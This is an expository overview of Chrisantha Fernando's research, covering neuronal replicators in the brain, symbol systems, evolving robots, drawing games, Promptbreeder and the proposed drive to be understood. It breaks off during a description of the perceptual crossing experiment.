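# Chrisantha Fernando on thought, machine agency and consciousness

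## Thought as natural selection in the brain, 2008 to 2013

Chrisantha Fernando is a researcher in artificial life and machine learning who has long studied how a mind produces new ideas. Between 2008 and 2013, he worked with the Hungarian evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and others to propose that ideas evolve by natural selection in the brain while a person thinks. Under their neuronal replicator hypothesis, the brain copies patterns of neural activity or connection, makes errors in some of the copies and keeps the versions that work best. Fernando later came to believe that open-ended thought also needs symbols.

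Fernando studied medicine at Oxford, took a master's degree in evolutionary and adaptive systems at Sussex and wrote a doctorate on simulating the origin of life with Szathmáry, according to HowTheLightGetsIn's *Chrisantha Fernando*, a 2023 festival biography. *Natural Selection of Paths in Networks* (Fernando, Vasas and colleagues, 2011) lists his affiliations in December 2010 as Sussex and the National Institute for Medical Research in London. By 2012 he was at both Queen Mary, University of London, and Sussex. A paper from December 2019 and his papers of 2025 list his address as Google DeepMind.

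### Selection without copying

The idea that something like natural selection shapes the brain goes back at least to William James in 1890. Its best-known modern version is Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection. *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) presents it as a population theory of the nervous system. A neuronal group is a set of tightly connected cells that mostly fire together. When a group responds well to a stimulus, its synapses strengthen, while those of other groups weaken. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained in 1989 that he could find no worthwhile analogy between Edelman's theory and natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod replied that the analogy was perfectly good.

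Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, traced the quarrel to two meanings of the word "selection". The stricter meaning requires what the biologist John Maynard Smith called units of evolution, which are things that multiply, pass on their traits and vary in ways that their copies can inherit. Natural selection occurs in a population of these units when some of the inherited traits affect survival or reproduction. Neither fire nor a mule is a unit of evolution, because fire multiplies but a new fire does not inherit the traits of the one that lit it, and a mule has inherited traits but cannot multiply.

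The looser meaning comes from the population geneticist George Price, who wrote down how the average of any trait changes over one step:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the trait of item i, wᵢ is its fitness (the factor by which its amount grows or shrinks) and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance is positive when items with more of the trait grow more. The last term is the average change in the trait within each item, weighted by fitness.

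In a simple example, two neuronal groups are equally likely to fire when a stimulus arrives. Group A's wiring gives the right response with probability 0.2 and group B's with probability 0.8, so the average is 0.5. Reward then halves A's chance of firing (w = 0.5) and raises B's by half (w = 1.5). Average fitness is 1, the covariance is 0.15, and the average probability of a right response rises to 0.65. This is selection in Price's sense, even though there are still only two groups and neither has passed anything to the other. If B's wiring also changes as B strengthens, so that its probability of a right response falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the last term of Price's equation is −0.075, which cancels half of the gain.

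Price meant his equation to be this general. He remarked that it describes choosing a radio station by turning a dial as readily as it describes biological evolution. Because the equation is so general, it gives no procedure. It relates averages across one step, and nobody can run it forward over many generations without further information.

Edelman's groups meet Price's criteria but not Maynard Smith's, because they never multiply, so Fernando and colleagues class his theory as selectionist but not Darwinian. They classify the theory of the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux the same way. In his theory, the growing brain makes more connections than it needs and then keeps the useful ones. As he first described it, this happens only once, whereas evolution runs over many generations. For adult thinking, he proposed that spontaneous activity produces "pre-representations" and that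 the brain stores a few of them. He allowed these to recombine but gave no mechanism for passing a useful property from one to another. In the models he built with Stanislas Dehaene, the search is essentially a random walk biased by reward.

### What copying adds to a search

This is more than a dispute over the word "Darwinian" only if copying improves a search. The 2012 review illustrates the question with robots looking for the highest point in a mountainous landscape. A lone robot that keeps only its uphill steps is a hill-climber, and it can get stuck on a minor peak. Adding robots that ignore one another is wasteful, because each stuck robot stays stuck. It helps to give higher robots a larger share of the available steps, and Fernando and colleagues place reinforcement learning, Changeux's synapses and Edelman's groups in this category. But the robots in such a search still have no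 information about one another's positions. If the highest robot can call others to its position, that location is copied from one robot to the next, and the search has a unit of evolution. Genetic algorithms and the adaptive immune system work this way, and so would neuronal replicators.

Copying should matter most when good solutions are rare and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, so no chemist can make and test every one. Laboratories find working molecules by copying, mutating and selecting them. In simulations, a population of 10,000 RNA molecules typically needs about 100 generations to reach a target function. Fernando and colleagues expect the brain to contain a similarly tiny fraction of its possible wiring patterns. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a bad variation does little harm.

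They tested the claim on a simulated robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light. A perfect controller scored 1.0 and a random one about 0.02 on average. Each search method got 8 million evaluations. Hill-climbers that restarted from random points averaged 0.15 or less and never scored above 0.3. A population of hill-climbers in which the better ones did more of the searching averaged 0.38. When the team added only copying to that program, it found a perfect controller in all 85 runs.

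For this task, the comparison isolates the effect of copying very cleanly. But the task was designed to be hard, with noisy scores and a few good regions far apart. According to the review, restarted hill-climbers may do as well or better on smoother landscapes, and in the 1990s one of them beat a genetic algorithm on a well-known test problem. No one has fully explained why populations do better on some problems. The comparison also left out gradient learning, the method used to train most modern neural networks, so it shows an advantage over blind hill-climbing but not how copying compares with better-informed learning.

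### Copying connections

Neurons do not divide, so a brain that evolved its ideas would need some other way to copy them. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, gave the first detailed proposal. They started from DNA, where loose nucleotides pair with those of the old strand and then bond to one another to form the new one. The neural counterpart of the pairing is a topographic map, a bundle of parallel connections that joins each neuron in a parent layer to one neuron in an offspring layer. The counterpart of the bonding is harder to achieve, because the offspring layer has to acquire the connections within the parent layer, and axons do not transmit a list of those connections.

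The model recovers those connections from spike timing. Random stimulation makes the parent neurons fire a few times a second. If neuron A has a strong connection to neuron B, B fires just after A. The map carries both spikes up to the offspring layer, where A′ fires just before B′. Synapses there follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule known from experiments. A synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. The synapse from A′ to B′ therefore strengthens until it matches the one from A to B.

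The method copied a chain of 50 neurons whose strong links did not interact without error. It did much worse on the 15 ways of wiring three neurons that the team tried, copying 2 correctly, or 8 when the team lowered the stimulation to about one spike a second. The failures resemble familiar errors of causal reasoning. If one neuron drives two others and reaches one slightly sooner, the rule adds a false link between those two. If A drives B and B drives C, it adds a false direct link from A to C. Two neurons that drive each other tend to lose both links.

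Fernando and colleagues made two repairs. First, they added observer neurons that compare each parent cell with its offspring cell. These neurons weaken the offspring cell's inputs if it fires when its parent has not, and strengthen them if it stays silent when it should fire. At the higher rate of stimulation, this brought the score to 7 correct copies, 5 roughly correct and 3 wrong. Second, they added inhibitory neurons that stop a spike from travelling further within a layer if it came from inside that layer. Each stimulation then reveals only direct connections, so larger circuits can be copied.

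They used the repaired mechanism to run evolution on the smallest possible scale, with one parent and one offspring. After each copy, the program added a random synapse to the offspring, compared the two layers and erased the worse one. A six-neuron network came very close to a target wiring pattern within 300 generations, and a ten-neuron network with 90 possible connections also evolved successfully.

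These runs show that the copying is faithful enough for improvements to accumulate, but they do not show a network solving a problem, because fitness was measured as closeness to a wiring diagram the experimenters had chosen. The mechanism is also slow. Each copy in the three-neuron tests took 1,000 simulated seconds, so 300 generations would last about three and a half days. That pace fits the gradual transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the cortex, which the authors suggest as one use, better than it fits ideas that form within minutes.

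The model also requires a single spike to be enough to make the next cell fire, but measured connections between cortical cells raise the chance of firing by at most 20 percentage points, and usually by far less. The authors answer that neurons may respond to single spikes under heavy background bombardment, including during some phases of sleep. The simulations assume a perfect one-to-one map. Such maps are not found everywhere, but the cerebellum comes close, and an imperfect map might serve as a source of mutations. Chemical signals must also open and close the paths between layers, switch plasticity on and off, and reset the losing layer. The authors grant that there is less evidence for observer neurons that strengthen inputs than for those that weaken them. They present the model partly as a theoretical exercise that would keep some value even if the brain contained no such replicators.

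### Copying activity, and learning causes

In "The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis" (2010), Fernando, Goldstein and Szathmáry used a simpler method, copying the activity itself. Their model uses bistable neurons, which stay on or off until something switches them, so a row of them can store a string of ones and zeros. A topographic map connects that row to a second one, but inhibition blocks the connection. When the inhibition lifts, the on-off states are copied to the second row, which holds the pattern by itself once the inhibition returns. Any neuron that ends up in the wrong state counts as a mutation. The copying can be quick because there is no hidden wiring to reconstruct. In a conference talk of the same title, Szathmáry gave copying times for the various candidate units ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

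The 2010 simulations added Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The connections store which elements occurred together in earlier good patterns and bias later copies towards those combinations. With this memory, the search could find the best solution after repeatedly reaching solutions that were only locally best. Fernando and colleagues point out that genes cannot learn associations between their variants in this way, so evolution in the brain might in one respect work better than evolution in nature. The simulations assume less than the 2008 work, but they still need an orderly map, gates that open at the right moment and some signal that scores each pattern. The neurobiologist William Calvin had earlier proposed that activity patterns spread over hexagonal patches of cortex, but he never turned the idea into a working model, and evidence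 is lacking for the ring of excitation it needs around each cell.

Another candidate unit is the route that activity takes through a network. In *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, Fernando, Vasas and colleagues (2011) showed natural selection among such routes, mostly in an abstract network, and only roughly outlined how spiking neurons might implement it. Routes can share neurons, and they mutate and recombine as synapses form and disappear.

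*From Blickets to Synapses* (2013) turns the copying mechanism into a theory of causal inference, which psychologists had already measured in young children. The title refers to experiments in which some objects, called "blickets", set off a toy machine and others do not. Children work out which objects are blickets from a handful of demonstrations. If A and B together set off the machine, and then A does so alone, children come to doubt that B is a blicket. Psychologists call this backwards blocking. In a related case, called screening-off, B is followed by the effect only when A is also present, and children discount B as a cause.

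The 2013 model reproduces both patterns with spiking neurons. It combines spike-timing-dependent plasticity with competition between synapses onto the same neuron, so that when one strengthens, the others weaken. The result resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule from animal learning research, in which a link changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted from all the cues present together. Delays between neurons let the network learn how long an effect takes as well as what causes it.

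In 2008 Fernando and colleagues described causal inference as a lucky by-product of copying. Five years later causal inference was the main subject, and the model had to fit human behaviour. In the later model, competition between synapses also did work that the earlier model gave to special error-correcting neurons. This makes the copying mechanism more believable, because a circuit that can learn the causal structure of outside events can also learn the structure of another circuit from its spikes. The later model does less to support the case for evolution in the brain, because on this account a child's judgement about blickets needs only one network that learns, not a population of competing copies.

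### Objections and evidence

Crick complained that Edelman's theory contained no units of evolution. This does not apply to Fernando's models, which are built to contain such units. Crick also objected to Edelman's simulation of sensory cortex, in which a tangle of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. He granted that this showed a selection of synapses, but thought the change too drastic to call a selection of groups. In Price's terms, change within the items outweighed the covariance. This second objection does apply to Fernando's models, because a copying mechanism that makes too many errors destroys what selection has gained.

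*Novelty and imitation within the brain* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2021) measures how much neural noise evolution can tolerate in a newer model, which Szathmáry's group built without Fernando. Its units are the output signals of recurrent networks, each with 1,000 simulated neurons. Neighbouring networks compare their signals, and the one with the best signal trains the others to reproduce it. A row of these networks found the shortest tour of ten Hungarian cities in 11 generations. On more abstract problems, the population improved in jumps and kept its gains between them. When the team raised the noise level, accumulated information collapsed at a sharp threshold, whereas weakening selection caused only a gradual decline. Czégel and colleagues suggest using this threshold to define neural replication, so that copying counts as replication if it is accurate enough for evolution to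 work. In principle, researchers could then address Crick's worry by measuring whether copying in the brain is that accurate.

It is harder to show that the brain would need any of this, because learning rules without copying can produce the same mathematics. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, then divides by the average. The standard equation for a population under selection likewise multiplies the frequency of each type by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. In 2011 Yonatan Loewenstein showed that synapses which change with the covariance between reward and neural activity lead to the same equation, although nothing in them replicates. Behaviour that fits the equation therefore does not show whether the brain contains replicators.

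Fernando and colleagues accept the equivalence but reply that the equation only tracks the frequencies of existing types, whereas real replicators can produce types that nobody listed in advance. They also reject the claim, made by an earlier critic of Edelman, that search without replicators is no better than random. The hypothesis therefore depends on there being mental problems with search spaces vast and rugged enough to justify maintaining a population of replicators. Czégel and colleagues suggest action planning, language and causal reasoning as candidates, and grant that a brain with limited energy and space would evolve such a system only if it brought a qualitative advantage. Their own copying step relies on an artificial training algorithm, and they leave open how a real brain would score the signals.

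The 2012 review says that "for the time being we do not know" whether neuronal replicators exist. It cites evidence that one neuron's response characteristics can spread to another, which is copying of the most limited sort. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (2015) still reports no experimental verification. The Insight research project, described in FETFX's *Understanding and replicating language processing research in robots using Darwinian neurodynamics*, set out to examine the hypothesis through simulation, neurophysiology and psychology.

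The closest thing to a direct test used living cells. In *Encoding Temporal Regularities and Information Copying in Hippocampal Circuits* (2019), Roberts, Kern and colleagues, including Fernando, grew neurons from newborn rats on grids of 60 electrodes. For an hour they stimulated one region and then another after a fixed delay. An hour later, the cultures' spontaneous activity still showed the delay, with average intervals of 53, 98 and 196 milliseconds after training at 50, 100 and 200. Training with random delays left no such interval. The team then used activity from cultures trained at 100 milliseconds to stimulate untrained ones, and in 11 such experiments the new cultures acquired the interval.

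This makes one part of the hypothesis more credible, because real neurons can take on a timing pattern from the activity of other neurons. But the pattern was a single interval, and the experimenters transferred it themselves by filtering the recorded spikes and converting them into pulses their equipment could deliver. Roberts and colleagues say nobody has directly demonstrated copying within the brain, and two years later Czégel and colleagues still wrote "if neuronal replicators exist". To settle the question, someone would have to record a pattern passing from one circuit to another through the brain's own connections, and a third circuit inheriting an error in that copy.

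## From symbols in the brain to symbols in public, 2011 to 2024

The neuronal replicator models showed how a brain might copy patterns, but not what those patterns could express. Fernando (2013), in Part 1 of *Design for a Darwinian Brain*, argued that open-ended thought requires the patterns to be the symbol structures of a physical symbol system. In 2024, he and two colleagues were studying the symbols people make for one another, and they opposed theories that require specialist symbol modules in the brain.

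### Thought compared to chemistry

A physical symbol system builds, combines and transforms symbol structures by rules. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) sets out the classical version, in which symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Fernando made the weaker claim that open-ended thought needs symbols, and he allowed that the brain may also contain many units without them, such as a network that predicts where a finger will move next.

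He took his criteria from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1988 they argued that connectionism, which explains the mind by networks of simple units without explicit symbols, failed to account for three properties of thought. Productivity is the ability to build indefinitely many thoughts from a finite set of parts. A speaker can extend "the dog barked" to "the dog that chased the cat barked" and keep going. Systematicity means that anyone who can form one thought can also form related ones, so anyone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary". Compositionality means that a part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears, as "brown" does in "brown cow" and "brown shoe".

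Fernando pointed out that chemistry has all three. A limited set of atoms can form an unlimited number of molecules. Chemists learn general rules about how atoms combine instead of memorising a list of reactions, just as people don't learn a language by memorising phrases. A hydrogen atom makes roughly the same contribution to every molecule that contains it. He also found a counterpart to meaning in how a molecule reacts. For example, the shape of a signalling molecule inside a cell may stand for the amount of glucose outside.

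The comparison shows that a physical system can have these properties although nobody designed it. It also helps settle an old dispute between people who describe the mind as symbols and people who describe it as continuous change. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, countless reactions between discrete molecules make a chemical mixture oscillate smoothly and regularly. *sub project darwinian neurodynamics* (2013), a page of notes from a robotics project that Fernando led with Alex Churchill, lists uniting the two views as an aim. The comparison is weaker on meaning, because a thought can be false, but a molecule that reacts unexpectedly has not made a mistake. Fernando suggested that biological adaptations have a kind of truth value because they can be fit or unfit, and granted that philosophers might not accept this.

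Chemists came to believe in atoms because compounds break down into fixed proportions and elements combine in ratios of small whole numbers. Fernando looked for similar evidence about thought in the psychologist Gary Marcus's work with seven-month-old infants. The infants could tell ABA sound patterns from ABB patterns, even when the sounds were new to them. Marcus concluded that they had extracted a rule about placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Many neural networks of the time could not do this, because what they learned about one input did not carry over to another. Several researchers tried to explain the result with networks that had no explicit symbols, and Marcus accused them of building the rule into the design.

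### Symbols made of spikes

In *Symbol manipulation and rule learning in spiking neuronal networks*, Fernando (2011) had already proposed how neurons might implement such a system. A symbol in this model is a precisely timed pattern of spikes across several neurons, and a string of symbols travels along a chain of cells. The connections into a detector neuron have different delays, so the spikes of one particular symbol all reach it together and make it fire. It then writes a new pattern into the chain just ahead of the old one. The chain's neurons need a moment to recover before they can fire again, so the old pattern dies out. The detector thus carries out a rule of the form "replace X with Y".

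An inhibitory neuron can block this rule until another symbol, T, is present. With enough rules like this, one starting symbol can grow into a string that obeys a grammar. The rules can also evolve. Through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, one neuron learns the rule that another applies, sometimes with errors, and selection keeps the rules that work.

This gave the neuronal replicators something more useful to copy than a row of ones and zeros, but Fernando recognised that real tissue might not transmit the spike patterns accurately enough. The model also doesn't fully meet his own definition of a symbol system, adapted from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which the rules are themselves made of symbols. In the model, a symbol can switch a rule on or off, but a neuron's delays determine the rule, and changing the symbols does not rewrite it.

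### A robot that sets its own tasks

Most robots built for open-ended learning at the time learned to predict what they would sense after each action. Fernando thought this would fail where causes are hidden, because a robot cannot search through every hidden cause it might imagine. He saw more promise in "options", a method of bundling simple actions into longer routines that a robot can combine. But engineers usually chose the routines by hand, and none of the models he reviewed searched for new ones by random variation.

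In the published version of the paper, Fernando also criticised two neural networks whose designers had presented them as alternatives to explicit symbols. Nicolas Rougier and colleagues had built one that learned to sort cards by rules that changed, and they acknowledged that it never had to perform an entirely new task. The other, by Jun Tani and Stefano Nolfi, had higher-level modules that predicted when lower-level ones would take control. Fernando argued that the possible combinations of modules would become unmanageable in a robot with many senses and joints. These are good reasons to want parts that a learner can recombine, but weaker reasons to want explicit symbols, since a network might learn to reuse parts without them.

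In Part 2 of *Design for a Darwinian Brain* (2013), Fernando, Vasas and Churchill proposed an architecture whose main novelties were a language for behaviour with all three of Fodor and Pylyshyn's properties and the robot's ability to invent its own tasks, or "games". *Action Molecule for Visual Reaching* (2013), a post in an online notebook on the project, gives an example. One "atom" finds an object in the camera image, another computes the distance between the hand and the object, and a third turns that distance into a movement. Linked, they form an "action molecule", and the distance atom can be used in other molecules too. A game atom scores the molecule by how close the hand stays to the target. In *evolving crawling* (2013), a companion post, the molecules also contain timed sequences, in which one motor atom triggers the next after a delay and may loop back to the start.

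The notebook scores each game by how much the results of the molecules playing it vary. Suppose four molecules all score 0 at one game, all score 10 at another, and score 1, 4, 6 and 9 at a third. The first game, which none of them can play, and the second, which all of them have mastered, have no variance, so they die out. The third survives because selection can favor the better players. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, a reward that an agent generates for itself, which other robotics researchers were already studying. The post bases its justification on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance. But the theorem counts only differences that offspring inherit, and a game with random scores also has high variance, even though it offers nothing to learn. The project's July notes describe a similar concern that another scoring method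 might reward endless progress at trivial goals, such as classifying pictures by a single pixel and then by the next one.

In *A Cognitive Architecture made of a Bag of Networks* (2014), Churchill, Vasas and colleagues tested a version of the behaviour language on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each unit of evolution was a "bag" of separate networks that controlled the robot together. The program tested two bags at a time and replaced the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. In simulation, one population evolved to move the robot across the floor by rocking it on its back, and the best distance rose from about 0.3 to nearly 0.5 metres. Another evolved to raise the robot's torso. Its best bag had three active networks, which scored 575, 459 and 272 separately and 807 together. The team also hung a real Nao in a baby bouncer. When they removed the cushion under its feet, its performance fell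 sharply, then recovered and passed its previous level within a few hundred trials.

The robot learned each of these tasks separately. Churchill and colleagues had wanted it to accumulate skills, so that a solution to one task would help with the next, but they said they had not achieved this. They called the architecture "too rich", because it allowed so many networks that evolution struggled to find good ones. They also did not compare it with a controller that lacked the modular language, so the experiments give little evidence that symbols make learning more open-ended.

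### Drawings and prompts

In his later work at DeepMind, Fernando turned from symbols in the brain to symbols outside it. In *From Language Games to Drawing Games*, Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues (2020) asked how a machine might invent ways of depicting things. In earlier research on language games, a sender and a receiver learned a code together. But a drawing usually has to be understood by people who have never learned the artist's code, so the viewer in a drawing game starts with a visual system already trained on the world and learns little or nothing new.

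The paper illustrates the range of possible codes with a triangle. Someone could represent it by a photograph, three lines, three dots at the corners, the word "triangle" or a compressed computer file. Most people understand the three lines at once and the file not at all, but both follow a rule that extends to new triangles. If a turtle stood for one triangle and the letter "w" for another, nobody could work out the sign for a third. Fernando and colleagues therefore looked for lawful mappings, in which a small change in the thing produces a small change in the drawing. This resembles the systematicity of 2013, but it now concerns the relation between a public mark and the world.

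In the simplest game, one agent saw a yellow circle and made a drawing, and another had to judge whether the drawing matched its own scene. Both agents learned, but the drawings did not come to resemble the scene. In other games, the drawer's reward depended on whether a network could reconstruct the scene or convert one drawing into another. Across the first five games, the drawings showed some resemblance only when the reward depended on a network that had been trained on scenes and never on drawings. These preliminary experiments used very simple pictures, but they suggest that drawings look like things, while words usually do not, because resemblance saves the viewer from having to learn. Resemblance also has limits, since a map of Mount Fuji looks nothing like a tourist's photograph, and its inventor had to imagine the mountain from above.

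*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) applied natural selection to written symbols. Its units of evolution are prompts, or text instructions for a large language model. The program tests two units on a batch of questions and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better, much as in the robot experiments. The language model mutates the prompts by rewriting them according to other prompts, which also mutate, so the system evolves its own methods of variation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the evolved prompts reached 83.9 per cent with Google's PaLM 2 model, a good score in 2023 that later models easily exceeded. The method avoided the two hardest problems of the brain models, because a computer copies text perfectly and fitness can be measured using questions with known answers. It also reduced the problem that had stopped the robots, since a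 language model's rewrites usually make sense, unlike most random changes to a network.

### From animal tracks to messages

In *The origin and function of external representations* (2024), Fernando, Simon Osindero and Dylan Banarse turned to how humans came to make public symbols. They define an external representation as an object or performance whose function is to communicate about something else, such as a mime, a drawing or a sentence. By this definition, a tracker who copies a lion's footprint in the mud to warn a companion makes an external representation, but the lion's own footprint isn't one, even if the tracker learns from it, because the lion did not leave it to inform anyone.

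Their account begins with people reading tracks and other signs in the bush, and ends with intentional communication. Reading a track already connects a visible mark with an absent animal, and it needs no cooperation. For this to become communication, someone has to notice that other people respond to marks, then make a mark to get that response. The others have to recognise that the mark was meant for them.

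The authors place such exchanges in a space of games between a sender and a receiver. In tracking, the animal is an unwilling sender that would often do better to leave no trace. In other games both sides gain. In *Self-Assembling Games*, Barrett and Skyrms (2015) describe how an animal may bare its teeth before biting, and others learn to read the cue and back off. Feedback then exaggerates the display until it becomes a threat signal. Neither animal has to deliberate, so signalling alone does not require intention, and a theory of human communication has to explain what intention adds. One likely answer is speed, because a threat display depends on a long history of feedback, while a good mime can succeed the first time anyone performs it.

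The 2024 paper assumes only minimal neural mechanisms and opposes theories that require specialist modules with inner symbols. The drawing games give this view some support on the receiver's side, because a network trained only on scenes could act as the viewer. They give it less support on the sender's side, because the drawing agents improved through repeated reward, whereas a person can invent a mime on the spot for an audience that has never seen it.

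The authors also appeal to archaeological evidence, which can date surviving marks but cannot easily reveal the thinking behind them. In 2020, Fernando and colleagues put early drawings at about 60,000 years ago and the use of red pigments at about 200,000. The delay fits the idea that people gradually invented public symbols with brains that could already use them. It fits equally well with an inner symbol system that evolved earlier and left no trace until people began to draw. Mimes and spoken words do not survive, so the oldest drawing shows only the latest possible date for the start of external representation.

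### Are the two views compatible?

The two positions are compatible. In 2013 Fernando wanted a brain that could learn new symbol systems during life, and he did not propose an innate module with a fixed set of symbols. People could first learn symbols from one another and then rehearse them privately, as in inner speech. The copying mechanisms of the earlier work could then operate on these symbols.

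They conflict because the 2013 argument makes an inner symbol system necessary for open-ended thought, so people would have needed one before they could invent a rich set of public symbols. If simpler mechanisms were enough for that invention, that argument was wrong. In the introduction to their 2020 work on public symbols, Fernando and colleagues did not mention the earlier argument or explain why they had left it. The robots' failure to accumulate skills may have been one reason. Language models also weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's case, because they are neural networks without a hand-built symbol system, yet they produce and interpret an unlimited range of new sentences. A defender of inner symbols can reply that training may have created such a system inside the network.

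Nativists, who hold that the mind starts life with specialised structure, have a good reply, based on evidence that Fernando himself once used. Marcus's infants distinguished ABA from ABB months before they could speak or draw, so they can hardly have acquired the rule by using public symbols. Tracking animals raises the same difficulty earlier in history. In 2013 Fernando suggested that inner symbols become useful when a mind has to guess at hidden causes, and an animal that has left only footprints is a hidden cause. Nativists can therefore say that the 2024 account starts with people who already have the ability it should explain.

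Modelling work adds detail to this reply. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) reports results consistent with three minimal requirements for basic symbolic thought. A brain must be able to assign things to roles temporarily, represent relations with more than one role, and match the relations in one situation to those in another. All three seem useful for understanding a mime of a lion chasing a man, since the viewer has to work out which performer is the lion and match the chase to a real or possible one. But the paper does not try to prove that human thought uses a symbol system. Fernando, Osindero and Banarse could also accept that brains have these abilities, but argue that they are general ones that evolved for other purposes and not a specialist module. The disagreement would then be mostly about how much structure a brain can have before it counts as having inner symbols.

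Researchers could test the 2024 view by building agents without dedicated symbol machinery and seeing whether they invent mimes or drawings that strangers understand at first sight. Success would show that simple mechanisms can be enough, but not that human ancestors relied on them. It would also not explain why other animals do not draw, even though many read tracks and scents very well. If the difference is not a symbol module, it may be what humans want from one another. In 2025 Fernando and his colleagues proposed that humans have a drive to be understood.

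## The drive to be understood and the goals of machines, 2025

In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), Fernando, Banarse and Osindero proposed that humans have an inborn drive to understand other people and to be understood by them, even without outside reward. The drive is toward mutual awareness, in which two people understand each other and each knows that the other understands them. They think this drive arose during the Palaeolithic and made language and art possible.

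The proposal builds on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on shared intentionality, the ability of individuals to align their intentions, goals and views of the world in a way that each can recognise. Tomasello argues that humans, unlike apes, find this rewarding in itself, and that children sometimes enjoy working together more than getting the prize. Critics objected in 2006 that he had not explained what this motive consists of, or how a brain would recognise a shared experience. Fernando and colleagues tried to answer them by defining the motive as a reward that a program can compute.

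They attempted this only for primary intersubjectivity, the exchange of looks, sounds and movements between two individuals, such as a baby and its mother. Secondary intersubjectivity adds something for the two to attend to, as when a child points at a dog. External representations belong to this later stage because they are always about something else.

### How a learned skill could become a drive

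Fernando and colleagues suggest that the drive to be understood evolved through the Baldwin effect, by which skills that each generation has to learn can gradually become inherited. If hunters who coordinate well leave more children, and differences in how fast people learn to coordinate are partly genetic, the genes for fast learning spread. Over many generations, children need less experience to acquire the skill, and some of it may become innate.

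Fernando had already studied this effect in machine learning. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), he, Sygnowski and colleagues evolved neural networks that had to learn a new task in each short lifetime. Offspring inherited their parents' starting weights and learning settings, with mutations, but nothing that the parents had learned. In one task, each network saw ten points from a sine wave of random height and phase and had to fit the wave in five rounds of learning. No fixed curve fits every wave, so evolution could not make learning unnecessary. But the evolved networks produced a sine wave before they saw any data, and needed only a few adjustments.

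In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some trials and backwards in others. The Baldwinian population learned to do both, while a second population that also inherited its parents' learned weights got stuck running backwards. The second population did better when the target speed rose in small steps, because the solution to one trial was a good start for the next. The Baldwin effect therefore had the advantage when tasks varied widely, and it passed on a bias towards learning certain things quickly.

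A drive to be understood would be a bias of this kind. If early humans faced constantly changing communication problems, a readiness to work out new signals would have served them better than a fixed set of gestures. But neither project evolved such a drive. The 2018 networks inherited weights and settings such as the learning rate, not a new reward, and in 2025 the authors wrote the rewards by hand.

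In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (June 2025), Fernando, Banarse and Osindero add that the steadiest selection pressure may have come from childcare, because human babies depended on care from several adults. They present this as the emotional groundwork on which the Baldwin effect could build. But the Baldwin effect may not be necessary, because selection could also have favoured babies who sought attention directly, without anyone first learning the skill.

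### Evidence from infants and deaf children

Fernando and colleagues cite reports that babies only 45 minutes old try hard to copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. This evidence is shaky. Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Neonatal Imitation* that it was not settled whether newborns imitate at all. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes a review of 37 experiments on 17 gestures, in which only tongue protrusion gave reliably positive results. A single gesture may have a simpler cause than imitation. Babies may stick out their tongues at anything that excites them, a hypothesis considered in *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*. However, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) studied 42 newborns frame by frame and reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* that they also imitated a head tilt and finger gestures.

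Even firm proof of imitation would not establish a uniquely human drive. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* includes pictures of newborn chimpanzees copying mouth movements, and chimpanzees did not develop language.

The still-face experiment gives better support. A caregiver who has been playing with a baby suddenly holds a neutral face, and the baby becomes distressed and tries to restart the exchange. Babies also become distressed when a video link delays the caregiver's responses by 30 seconds. The delayed face is just as lively but no longer responds to what the baby is doing, so babies seem to want a response and not just a friendly face. But they may not want it for its own sake. A baby needs a responsive adult for food and protection, so the distress could be a fear of losing care.

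Fernando and colleagues also imagine robots raising a group of newborns on a desert island. If the children developed a language, something inborn would have to explain it. The nearest real case is deaf children who grow up without a sign language and invent their own gestures, known as home sign. In June, Fernando and colleagues added the story of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven with no language. The neurologist Oliver Sacks saw in him a yearning for one. But as they had conceded in April, deaf children can watch other people use language, and those people respond to them. Home sign also gets children food and help, so its existence doesn't show whether they wish to be understood for its own sake or for those benefits.

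The two papers treat autism differently. The April paper suggests that autistic and non-autistic people may fail to connect because they establish mutual awareness in different ways, and notes that autistic people may coordinate better with one another. The June paper describes autism as partly a reduced motivation to understand and be understood. If the April account is right, the drive may be intact in autistic people, and autism provides little evidence about what happens when the drive is weak.

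### Two agents on a circle

It is hard to separate these motives by observing children, but in a simulation the experimenters know every reward. Fernando and colleagues adapted the perceptual crossing experiment, in which two people each use a mouse to move an avatar around a circle and feel a buzz when it meets something. It may meet the other person's avatar, a fixed object or a "shadow" that follows the other avatar at a constant distance. The shadow moves exactly as the avatar does, but when one person crosses the other's shadow, only the person crossing it feels a buzz, so the other has nothing to respond to. Like the delayed video, the shadow reproduces a partner's movements without the responses. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other.

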